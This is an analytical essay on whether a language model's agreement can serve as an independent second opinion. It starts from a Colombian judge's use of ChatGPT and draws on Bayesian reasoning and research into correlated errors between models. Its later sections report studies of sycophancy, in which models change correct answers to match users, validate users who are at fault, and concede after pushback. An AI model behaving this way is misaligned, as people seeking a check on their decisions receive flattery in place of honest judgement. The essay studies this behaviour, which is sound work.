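# Can a language model give an independent second opinion to someone who has already decided?

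## Consulting a model after the decision is made

A second opinion is another party's judgement on a question, sought as a check on a first judgement. Patients get one from another doctor, and litigants get something similar from a court of appeal. Since late 2022, anyone with an internet connection has also been able to ask a language model, a computer program that writes text in reply to a typed request. People often do so when they have already made up their minds. The conclusion they have reached is the prior decision, whether or not they tell the model about it. If the model agrees, they may feel that something has checked their reasoning. It is harder to establish whether anything has, as a Colombian court case illustrates.

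In 2022 a single mother in Cartagena, living in extreme poverty, asked her young son's health insurer to stop charging fees for his autism therapy and to pay for his travel to it. The insurer refused to waive the fees, so she brought a *tutela*, a fast-track action that Colombians can use to protect a fundamental right. A municipal judge ruled in her favour. The insurer appealed, and on 30 January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla García, a labour judge in the same city, upheld the ruling. His reasoning was conventional: he stated his thesis, listed the articles of the constitution that applied and cited a 2016 precedent with almost identical facts. He found that the insurer had not disproved the mother's lack of means, and that the fees were therefore a barrier to the boy's treatment.

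The judge then turned to ChatGPT to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted", as he put it. He typed four questions into version 3.5, the free version at the time, and copied the questions and answers into his judgment. *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, the ruling in which Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case, includes the exchange.

Padilla first asked whether an autistic minor is exempt from fees for his therapies. The answer began "Yes, that is correct" and cited Law 1753 of 2015 as the source of the exemption. He then asked whether judges should grant tutelas in such cases. The answer was that they probably should if the fees demonstrably harmed the child's right to health, though each case depended on its facts. He also asked whether the fee was a barrier to health care, and the answer was that it was in some cases, especially for families short of money. Last, he asked whether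 the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. The answer was yes, but it did not name any rulings. Padilla added that he did not intend to replace the judge's decision with the program's. He wanted to use the program to save time in drafting, after checking its answers.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

Two justices of the Constitutional Court and the national ombudsman pressed for a review, and ruling T-323 followed on 2 August 2024. The Court examined whether a judge or a program had decided the appeal, because a decision by a program would have violated the parties' right to due process. It found that the judge had decided the appeal and had consulted ChatGPT only after reasoning the case through and reaching his result, so the judgment stood. The evidence for that order was his sworn testimony and the layout of the judgment, where the ChatGPT passage follows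 the analysis of the case. The layout proves little about chronology, since people write up decisions in whatever order reads best, but the Court cited no evidence of a different order.

The Court was less satisfied with how the judge had used the tool. He had respected privacy, since he typed in nothing that could identify the boy, but he had only partly met the duties of transparency and responsibility. Printing the questions and answers was not enough for transparency, in the Court's view, because ChatGPT's answers vary with the context that the user supplies, and the judge had given only a partial account of his use. On responsibility, the Court criticized him for citing the wrong statute in a judgment where he assured readers that he had corroborated ChatGPT's answers. He cited Law 1753 of 2015, which is a national development plan. The rules on exemption are in an agreement of 2004,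 a ministerial circular of 2014 and a ministerial resolution of 2016.

The Constitutional Court had also tried the questions itself. In March 2024 three members of staff opened ChatGPT 3.5 on separate devices and accounts. One typed the judge's questions unchanged, one began each question by claiming to be a Colombian labour judge, and one claimed to be a law student in Colombia. The answer to the first question had once been "Yes, that is correct". Now it was that exemptions vary by country, with a suggestion to ask the local health system. The supposed judge got an answer about Colombia, where the exemption could depend on the type of disability and the family's finances. On the fourth question, the supposed judge's answer was yes, the Court had ruled favourably, while the student's was only that some of its rulings might have dealt with the fees. The Court concluded that the answers change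 with time and with what the user says about the context.

The staff forgot to ask the third question in its original form and, as far as the ruling shows, ran each version once, so nobody can separate the effect of a year's software updates from ordinary variation between runs. Still, this small demonstration suggests that the judge's wording was not enough by itself to make the program answer yes, at least in the later version.

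### Decided, but not checked

The Court's reasoning about validity depends on who decided, which is the right question for due process. Deciding before consulting a model shows that a person made the decision, but that person can still fail to correct an error after the consultation, so the order of events is not evidence that anyone checked the decision.

Padilla's own ruling is a fair example. The Constitutional Court agreed with him on the fees but found the transport order he had upheld too narrow, because it covered only trips to therapy and the boy also needed to reach specialists and diagnostic tests. None of the four questions concerned transport, so the consultation produced agreement on the fees and no advice on the order that the Court later corrected.

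He told the Court that he accepted the generated text because it fitted what he "intuitively" recognised as the direction of the Court's case law. Experienced judges naturally read this way, and it probably catches some nonsense, but it is circular as a check on the judge because it tests answers against his own view. An answer that contradicted him might have made him think again, or he might have left it out of the judgment, and no reader could tell which.

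The consultation lacked independence, which means that, given the true answer to the question, the adviser's verdict does not depend on what the user already thinks. If Padilla had leaned towards the insurer and asked whether insurers may lawfully charge autistic patients the ordinary fees, an independent adviser would have given him the same account of the law. Nobody tested this. The Court's staff varied who was asking but not the direction of the questions, so their exercise could not show whether ChatGPT would have agreed with the opposite ruling just as readily. The more readily it would have done so, the weaker its agreement was as evidence, and a simple ratio of probabilities measures how much weaker.

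### Four reasons for asking

Holding every consultation to this standard would be unfair. People who ask a model about a decision they have already made may want any of at least four things, and they do not always know which.

People who consult a model after deciding may want to check whether the decision is wrong. In *Judging AI*, Xavier Rodriguez (2025), a federal trial judge in Texas, suggested that judges could use a model this way, to "verify or question" the accuracy of a finished draft. Some people may instead treat the decision as closed and want better arguments for it, like those an advocate supplies. Others may want reassurance about a hard choice, or help with drafting the decision clearly and in good order.

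Someone who consults a model after deciding needs it to be independent only if they want the decision verified. A person who wants help with drafting needs an assistant that keeps to the decision, and a person collecting arguments for one side has no use for a neutral adviser. Reassurance is harder to classify. A friend who always agrees can provide the feeling, so the feeling itself doesn't require independence. But agreement often reassures people because they treat it as a check, and once they ask whether the feeling is justified, they are asking for verification.

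By his own account, Padilla wanted arguments and faster drafting. A tool that simply agreed with him could provide both, as long as it cited the right statutes. But the four answers in the grounds of his judgment all favored the mother, and the insurer's lawyers, or Padilla himself, could easily have mistaken them for independent support.

The Constitutional Court instead allows a judge to ask a general-purpose model descriptive questions, such as what autism spectrum disorder is or which sources to consult, provided that he takes care with the answers. He may not ask it how to resolve a case. This restriction makes sense as a protection for human judging, but it also rules out the most direct way to verify a decision, which is to give the model the case and see whether it reaches the same result.

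A useful second opinion has to be independent, but it also has to come from a source that is right more often than chance. In a survey reported by LawNext, one US federal judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the tool's memo were fake. Nothing in the judge's account suggests that the clerk's conclusions had influenced the tool, so its opinion may have been independent, but it was still useless.

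### How a model can come to agree

A language model is a statistical system that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It writes by repeating that prediction, adding each new fragment to the text so far. That text includes everything the user has typed, so a question and the opinions around it enter the same calculation. Fluent text can still be false, as the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the body that administers Colombia's courts, points out in its plain-language guide to ruling T-323.

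A language model trained only to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on human preferences. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns from many such marks to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well on that prediction. Much of a chatbot's helpfulness and politeness comes from this stage, although developers now mix it with other training, including tasks with checkable answers. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them, training will reward agreement as well as accuracy.

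Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes, wants or has done. A sycophantic model might tell a neutral questioner that a contract clause is unenforceable, but tell the person who drafted the clause that it should hold up.

Framing, meaning the wording, viewpoint and selection of facts in a question, can steer an answer even when the user states no view. Padilla's fourth question asked about favourable decisions and left out unfavourable ones. Rodriguez offers a subtler example, because he was trying to avoid bias. After publishing his findings on a Texas election law that restricted paid canvassing around postal ballots, he asked a model to write findings from the same trial record, without giving it his ruling. His first prompt produced a dozen pages, of which two or three were relevant, so he rewrote it and, as he acknowledges, built in some of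 his own judgments and assumptions. The new prompt asked for examples of the confusion that witnesses had experienced, and for conclusions "showing how" the law had limited the plaintiffs' speech. The output impressed him, but that wording leaves little room for a finding that the law had limited nobody's speech, so the prompt conveyed some of the judge's view even without the ruling.

An anchor is a number or verdict that someone sees before making a judgement and that pulls the judgement towards it. Buyers who have seen the asking price of a house, for example, tend to value it closer to that price than buyers who have not. When someone consults a model, the user's figure may anchor the model's answer, and the model's answer may anchor a user who is still undecided. Rodriguez raises the second danger for judges, and it is one reason to decide before asking. He pairs it with confirmation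 bias, the readiness to accept a result because it fits what one already believes, and deciding first does not protect against that.

### How judges use these tools

Surveys and usage records give some idea of how common such consultations are among judges, but none measures them directly. In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University contacted 502 randomly chosen US federal judges, and 112 replied. According to LawNext, 61.6% of respondents used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but 5.4% did so daily and another 17% weekly. Legal research was the main use, at 30%. About five judges (4.5%) reported using AI to "inform decisions" and about two (1.8%) to "make decisions". The margin of error is around nine percentage points for the full sample, and judges may well under-report a use that could embarrass them.

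Records of what judges typed avoid that last difficulty. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,559 Pakistani judges, roughly half of the country's trial bench. The researchers built an assistant called JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected it to a library of Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive the tool with training in its use, 180 to receive it with a general course on technology and law, and 182 to take the general course without the tool.

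In nearly 60% of the prompts, judges asked for information about law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already settled the conclusion or the output and wanted the model to produce, edit or format the text. In another fifth, judges handed over substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from them. The second group most closely matches Padilla's consultation, and it consists largely of drafting. Judges comparatively rarely asked for criticism of their own reasoning, which is the closest thing in the logs to verification. Training in the tool seems to have made judges more likely to make the decision themselves and ask the model to carry it out.

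None of this visibly harmed the courts' output. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district with the median share of trained judges resolved 6.3% more cases a year, while appeals per thousand resolved cases fell very slightly. Appeals are a loose measure of error, because losing parties appeal for many reasons and often cannot afford to appeal. Reversals by higher courts would be a better measure, but they may take several years to appear.

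## How much an agreeing answer should count

A model's agreement is evidence for a decision only if the model is more likely to agree when the decision is right than when it is wrong. If a model agrees with every decision, its agreement is not evidence that any of them is right.

The likelihood ratio measures how much an agreeing answer should count. It is the probability of getting that answer if the user is right, divided by the probability of getting it if the user is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the new odds that the user is right equal the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A user with a 70% chance of being right starts with odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33. An answer with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while one with a ratio of 3 triples them to 7, which is a probability of about 88%.

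### Independence given the truth

Two good doctors agree about most patients because both are usually right, so one diagnosis helps to predict the other even if the doctors have never met. That agreement is harmless, but a second opinion does need to be independent of the first given the truth, which here is whether the patient has the disease. Among patients who have it, the second doctor should be no more likely to find it when the first found it than when the first missed it. Among healthy patients, a false alarm from the first doctor should not make one from the second more likely.

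The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used this idea to show that extra supporters of an opinion can be worthless as evidence. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence for someone who already knows the guru's opinion. On learning that a follower agrees, that person should multiply the odds that the guru is right by the probability that the follower agrees when the guru is right, divided by the probability that the follower agrees when the guru is wrong. For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. They also don't change for a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, provided that the rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

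Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objected that Goldman's principle is not true in general, because deference can sometimes carry information. If a careful person has considered a dozen gurus and picked one, the choice is some evidence that this guru is reliable. This gives little reason to count a deferential model's agreement, though, because the model doesn't choose its users.

### A worked example

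This example assumes a yes-or-no question, a user who is right with probability 0.70, and a model whose blind accuracy, *a*, is 0.85. Blind means that the model neither knows nor can infer the user's view. The better models score about 0.85 on multiple-choice questions in Padilla's field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 such questions without internet access, and the three models behind the leader scored between 0.856 and 0.869. For written answers 0.85 would be generous, since no model averaged much above 0.45 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1.

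Suppose first that the model's errors are independent of the user's. If the user is right, a blind model agrees whenever it is also right, which has probability *a*. If the user is wrong, it agrees whenever it is also wrong, which has probability 1 − *a*, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. With *a* = 0.85, agreement is 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, times as likely when the user is right as when the user is wrong. Agreement therefore raises the user's odds of being right from 2.33 to 13.2, and the probability from 0.70 to about 0.93.

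Now let the model know what the user thinks. The yielding rate, *y*, is the share of cases in which a model that would have disagreed agrees once it knows the user's view. Assume for the moment that this rate is the same whether the user is right or wrong. A user who is right gets agreement in all the cases where the blind model would have agreed, plus a share *y* of the cases where it would have wrongly objected. A user who is wrong gets agreement in the cases where the blind model would have made the same mistake, plus a share *y* of the cases where it would have correctly objected. So the ratio for agreement is

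(*a* + (1 − *a*)*y*) / ((1 − *a*) + *ay*).

If *y* is 0.6, a figure chosen for illustration, the ratio is 0.94/0.66, or about 1.42. Agreement then raises a probability of 0.70 only to about 0.77.

| | Blind model agrees | Blind model disagrees | Yielding model agrees | Yielding model disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User right (700) | 595 | 105 | 658 | 42 |
| User wrong (300) | 45 | 255 | 198 | 102 |
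| Share of users who are right | 93% | 29% | 77% | 29% |

The blind model objects to 360 decisions, and the yielding model drops 60% of those objections. Of the dropped objections, 63 are mistaken and 153 are justified, so the number of wrong decisions the model approves rises from 45 to 198.

A more capable model helps little if it still yields to the user. As *a* approaches 1, the ratio for agreement rises only to 1/*y*. A model with perfect accuracy that yielded 60% of the time would therefore have a ratio of at most 1.67, enough to raise the probability that the user is right from 0.70 to 0.80. Agreement from the blind model with 85% accuracy raises it to 0.93. Someone checking a decision may therefore gain more from an ordinary model that hasn't seen the decision than from a much more capable one that has.

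Users rarely know the yielding rate, and if they assume it is zero, they trust the model's agreement too much. In the example, 856 of the 1,000 users hear that the model agrees. If they all conclude that they are 93% likely to be right, they expect about 60 errors among them, but there are 198. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a longer exchange. A user tells a chatbot what pattern they suspect, and the chatbot replies with examples that fit it. Even a user who reasons perfectly and doesn't want flattery becomes overconfident, because they treat the examples as a fair sample of the evidence.

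### Why an objection keeps its value

An objection from the yielding model is exactly as strong evidence as one from the blind model. The probability of an objection is (1 − *a*)(1 − *y*) when the user is right and *a*(1 − *y*) when the user is wrong. The factor 1 − *y* cancels, so an objection is still 5.67 times as likely when the user is wrong, and with either model it lowers the probability that the user is right from 0.70 to about 0.29. Yielding removes the same fraction of correct and mistaken objections, so the proportion of each among those that remain doesn't change.

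Objections fall from 36% of consultations to about 14%. Before asking, a user can't expect to become more confident on average, so the possible rise in confidence after agreement and the possible fall after an objection, each weighted by how often it happens, must balance. Since agreement comes about 86% of the time, it can't raise the user's confidence very much.

So a user who thinks a model tends to flatter has good reason to discount its praise but not its criticism. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, followed a 1985 model by Randall Calvert in arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader about a policy in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. The formula above supports only the weaker claim that a flattering model's objection is as informative as a blind model's. To get Calvert's result, the adviser has to go along with the leader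 when the case against the policy is weak and object when it is strong. This doesn't apply to an objection the user asked for, since the model would have produced it whether the case was weak or strong.

### When the model yields more to users who are right

A model might well yield more readily to good reasons than to bad ones. It might also be less confident in its wrong answers, and so easier to talk out of them. Either tendency would make it yield more often to users who are right than to users who are wrong.

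Suppose the model drops 80% of its mistaken objections but only 50% of its justified ones. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.69 and raises the probability that the user is right from 0.70 to about 0.80, slightly more than the 0.77 from indiscriminate yielding. Disagreement becomes stronger evidence by a wider margin, lowering the probability to 0.14 instead of 0.29, because the model would probably have dropped a mistaken objection. Calvert's result does hold in this case.

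Goldman allows for this kind of adviser. A second expert who hears the first expert's reasons, looks for flaws the first never considered and then agrees has added something, even though the first expert influenced the second's opinion. But for the model's agreement to count as much as a blind model's when *a* is 0.85, it would have to yield about 32 times as readily to users who are right as to users who are wrong. It could also yield more readily to users who are wrong, for instance if they argued harder. A model that dropped 20% of its mistaken objections and 90% of its justified ones would agree slightly more often with people who were wrong, so its agreement would count against them.

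A user's view is itself evidence, because the user may know things that the model does not, so the model arguably should move towards it to some extent. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy, starts from this premise and compares the model's shift with the one that Bayes' rule implies. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) likewise treats sycophancy about facts as moving further towards the user's belief than the belief warrants as evidence.

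An agreeing answer could still be a poor check. Suppose a model, before it is given the user's decision, rates that decision 40% likely to be right. It is then given the decision, along with the fact that such users are right 70% of the time. Combining the two figures makes the user about 61% likely to be right, so "yes, probably" would be an accurate answer. But the user started at 70%, and the model's original estimate alone should have lowered that to 61%. Hearing "yes, probably" is more likely to raise it, because the answer already includes the user's opinion and the user then counts that opinion again.

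### Mistakes that the user and the model share

Hiding the decision from the model prevents it from deferring to the person, but both can still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems*, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are independent whenever voters do not influence one another. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying each other, but if they all heard the same convincing liar, they will still tend to convict an innocent person. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) argue that jurors' votes normally depend on the truth only through the evidence they share, so a larger jury cannot correct evidence that misleads everyone.

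A user and a model can share a source of error. The user may have learned a legal rule from a popular but outdated summary, while the model learned it from hundreds of web pages that repeat the summary. The user also supplies the facts of the case, so a wrong date or a forgotten clause misleads both of them.

The worked example can be adjusted for errors that the model and the user share. If the blind model's overall accuracy stays at 0.85, but it is right 94% of the time when the user is right and only 64% of the time when the user is wrong, the correlation between their errors is about 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always err together. Agreement then has a ratio of 0.94/0.36, or 2.6, and raises the probability that the user is right from 0.70 to about 0.86, instead of 0.93. Disagreement becomes rarer, at 23% of consultations, and more serious, since it lowers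 that probability to 0.18. Developers publish overall accuracy, which is the same in both versions of the example. The user would need to know how accurate the model is on the questions that people like them get wrong.

### How alike the models are

Researchers have measured how much different models' errors overlap. This matters to anyone who asks several models the same question, or who got their original decision from one model and wants another to check it.

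Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. For another set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers allowed for company, design and size.

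This weakens an advantage that agreement would otherwise have on questions with many possible answers. If errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options, a model with 85% accuracy would choose the same wrong option as a mistaken user only 5% of the time, giving agreement a ratio of 17 (85% to 5%). If the user took the first answer from another model, and two mistaken models choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, the 5% becomes 9% and the ratio falls to 9.4. The ratio would be lower still if the second model were more likely to err on the questions that the first got wrong.

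The pattern is stronger on the Colombian benchmark, where models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to Manrique and colleagues. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905 but above the average model's score of about 0.75. A user who did not know which model was best would therefore have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random, so the researchers' conclusion that voting does not help is too harsh.

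At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but fifteen people guessing at random among four options would include a right answer on 98.7%. The figure therefore doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the group has more knowledge than a vote can extract.

### What five models are worth

Statisticians have a convenient formula for how much correlated advice is worth. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate a number, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two correlate at *r*. If the errors were independent, averaging the estimates would divide the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, by *n*. With correlation, the variance falls only to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of its original size. The average is therefore as precise as one from a smaller number of independent advisers, namely

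*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Five models whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent ones (5/3.4). A thousand would be worth only 1.67, because the formula can never exceed 1/*r*, here 1/0.6. Clemen and Winkler derived similar results in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) and found that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly.

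The formula concerns averages, so turning it into confidence about a yes-or-no question requires a further assumption. A simple one is that all five models repeat the same source on 60% of questions and answer independently on the rest. Their errors then have a correlation of exactly 0.6. If each model is right 85% of the time, all are blind, and all five agree with the user, the ratio is about 7.6 and the user's confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.95. Agreement from one blind model would already raise it to 0.93. A user who treated the five answers as independent and multiplied their ratios would reach 0.9999.

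Measurements of real panels give similarly small numbers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority answer of 100 human readers. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and five of them were enough to provide 90% of that. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the panel to 32 models on the same kind of question and again got about two votes. They warn that the number depends on the panel's purpose. The same 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people when the goal was to reproduce the spread of human opinion.

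People disagree about many sentence judgements of this sort, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli found only 2.7 effective votes even on the items where at least 80% of readers agreed. Errors are more correlated on numerical questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. The errors of different models correlated at 0.59, and 30 answers from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent answers.

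*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) comes closest to the situation of someone who has already decided. Li and Hai had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They reported a correlation of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families, but this describes a hidden tendency behind the votes and is higher than the correlation between the votes themselves. Where approval and rejection are equally likely, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between votes, which is close to Kohli's figure and would make five models worth 1.9 independent ones. The worked figure of 1.5 is therefore on the low side for yes-or-no questions.

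A panel is still useful because a split among its models warns the user that the majority answer is less reliable, and a user who asks only one model doesn't get that warning. All nine of Kohli's models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right on practically all of them. On the other items, where at least one model gave a different answer, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

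Choosing models from different companies makes their opinions only slightly more independent. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same company and 0.39 when they came from different companies, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after controlling for ability and subject.

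Choosing models by their measured behaviour works somewhat better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models write by measuring how well their answers compressed together. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. Li and colleagues improved accuracy slightly by replacing one or two strong models that duplicated each other with weaker ones that did not. Both methods need data that few users have.

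### Asking the same model again

If someone asks one model the same question five times and gets five yeses, those answers are close to one opinion for most purposes, even though chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and their answers can vary. Li and Hai estimated a median correlation of 1.00 between repeated verdicts from the same model, and a majority of three such verdicts was hardly better than a single one. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings. Where ten ratings were worth 1.8, twenty were worth only 1.9.

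The estimation questions show why. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers scattered independently around their average, as random draws should. But the average itself was off, and every draw from the same model shared that error. More draws therefore show more precisely what the model tends to answer, but they don't remove the error. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes the worst case, in which a model's most likely answer to a hard science question is wrong and a vote over more samples makes that answer more certain to win.

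Asking a model to reason at length before it answers does not make its repeated answers independent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models across five sets of questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. A reasoning model may still be the better adviser if it is wrong less often, but its agreement with itself is weaker evidence that it is right. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried varying the instructions instead, for example by telling one attempt to start from small cases and another to work backwards, and found that this did not work on competition mathematics.

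Asking a model the same question several times is modestly useful. If it approves a decision three times and rejects it twice, the user learns that the first yes was partly luck, which a single answer would not have shown. Five approvals rule out that kind of luck, but the model could still be wrong every time.

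## How models respond to a view the user has stated

The value of a model's agreement depends largely on its yielding rate, which is how often it changes its answer to match the user's view. Researchers estimate this rate by asking the model each question with and without the user's view and comparing the answers. A model that gives the same answer both times has not been sycophantic, even if it agrees with the user.

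*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on two kinds of question. About 3,100 questions had a correct answer, mostly in mathematics and general knowledge, and about as many had none, such as everyday moral dilemmas. Each model answered the plain question, then answered it again with a added note that the user thought the answer might be a different option. When the question had a correct answer, the suggested option was always wrong. Another version attributed the suggestion to a Stanford professor.

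When answering without written reasoning, GPT-3.5, from the same generation as the ChatGPT that Padilla consulted, switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one 32% of the time, and to the professor's wrong one 77% of the time. OpenAI's later o3-mini did so 5% and 22% of the time, respectively. Under the same condition, all six models gave up wrong answers more readily than correct ones. The user's suggestion replaced 13% of o3-mini's wrong answers, compared with 5% of its correct ones.

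That difference helps users because it makes a model yield more to those who are right. If o3-mini's rates are used in the earlier worked example, the model's agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 4.4, compared with 5.67 for the blind model. Agreement then raises the user's probability of being right from 0.70 to 0.91, instead of to 0.93. When the suggestion carries the professor's authority, the ratio is 2.7 and the probability 0.86. The calculation is rough because the suggestions in the test were never right, but a tentative remark to a fairly capable model about a factual question seems to make its agreement only slightly weaker as evidence.

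### Facts, opinions and repeated pushback

Yielding on a fact differs from yielding on an opinion, at least in some models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied conversations in which the user pushes back after the model's first reply. In the factual cases the model had corrected a false claim, and in the opinion cases it had declined to take the user's side. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to recognise when the model gave in on facts. They then tested the probe on the opinion cases.

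On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions in Google's Gemma 3 12B. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.91 on facts and 0.61 on opinions. Giving in on facts and on opinions therefore looks like nearly the same process in Gemma and like two processes in Llama. Both models are small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that keeps its answer on arithmetic when a user disagrees will do the same on whether to leave a job.

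Many users push back more than once. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of longer conversations in which models often adopted a user's inaccurate suggestions and compounded the errors from turn to turn. If a model dropped 30% of its remaining objections in each round, it would have dropped 66% of them after three rounds. A user who argues until the model agrees will usually get agreement, whether or not the user is right.

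A model's approval of what a user has done is harder to measure, because there is often no correct answer to compare it with. Someone who describes a quarrel with their sister may state no opinion but still hope to hear that she was unreasonable.

### ELEPHANT

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built the *ELEPHANT* benchmark to measure social sycophancy, which they define as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. They tested 11 models on four behaviours: validating the user's feelings or perspective, avoiding clear guidance, accepting the assumptions in a question, and siding with whoever tells the story. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and on a sample its labels matched the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

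In replies to 3,027 requests for advice, the models validated the user 72% of the time, compared with 22% for human advisers. They avoided direct guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for humans, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. The human replies came largely from Reddit, where people are blunter with strangers than most would be with a friend. An adviser can also validate someone's feelings before telling them that they are wrong. These gaps therefore show a difference in manner but don't establish that the models' judgements are worse.

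The test of taking sides comes closer to measuring independence. The researchers took 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the author was at fault. Readers had cleared the author in all of these posts. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite each story from the other party's point of view, then asked the models whether each narrator was at fault. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs of stories.

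That share limits how strongly "you were not in the wrong" counts as evidence. If the forum's readers are right about who was at fault, a model that clears both parties in 48% of pairs must clear at least 48% of the narrators who were at fault. It can clear at most 100% of those who were not, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.48, or about 2.1.

| Model | Cleared both parties | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
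|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 2.5 |
| Average of 11 models | 48% | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 1.5 |

Some of the verdicts that cleared both sides may be defensible. GPT-4o may have softened the facts when it changed the viewpoint of the stories, and in some quarrels nobody is at fault, but the forced choice didn't allow that answer. Still, every model read the same stories, so the stories alone can't explain such large differences between models.

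A model that does well on one test of sycophancy may not do well on another. Gemini was the least sycophantic model on *ELEPHANT* and GPT-4o was among the more sycophantic, but an earlier test of agreement with explicit claims found GPT-4o less sycophantic than Gemini.

### Is it 49 per cent or 49 points?

The most quoted figure on the subject comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), which reported that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The study tested 11 models on the same requests for advice, 2,000 forum posts in which readers had judged the poster to be at fault, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

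The paper's figures show that the reported 49% is a difference in percentage points. On the requests for advice, people approved in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%, a difference of 48 points. On the forum posts, the human rate was 0% and the models' rate 51%, so a relative increase can't be calculated. Stanford University (2026), in its account of the research, describes the 49 as an average over both sets, which fits differences of 48 and 51. The Decoder, a technology news site, likewise puts the individual models between 38 and 55 percentage points above the human rate on advice. The models therefore approved more than twice as often as people on the advice requests. The usual wording, that models approve 49% more often, understates this because most readers would take it to mean a rise from 39% to about 58%.

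The 87%, though, is a share of only the replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in a preprint with the same title. For the median model, these made up 885 of the 3,027 advice replies, so roughly a quarter of all replies explicitly approved and about 70% took no explicit position. The researchers excluded replies without an explicit position because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality, and they found the same pattern when they counted these replies in various ways. In the later experiments on people, participants often took neutral replies as approval, so leaving them out may understate approval.

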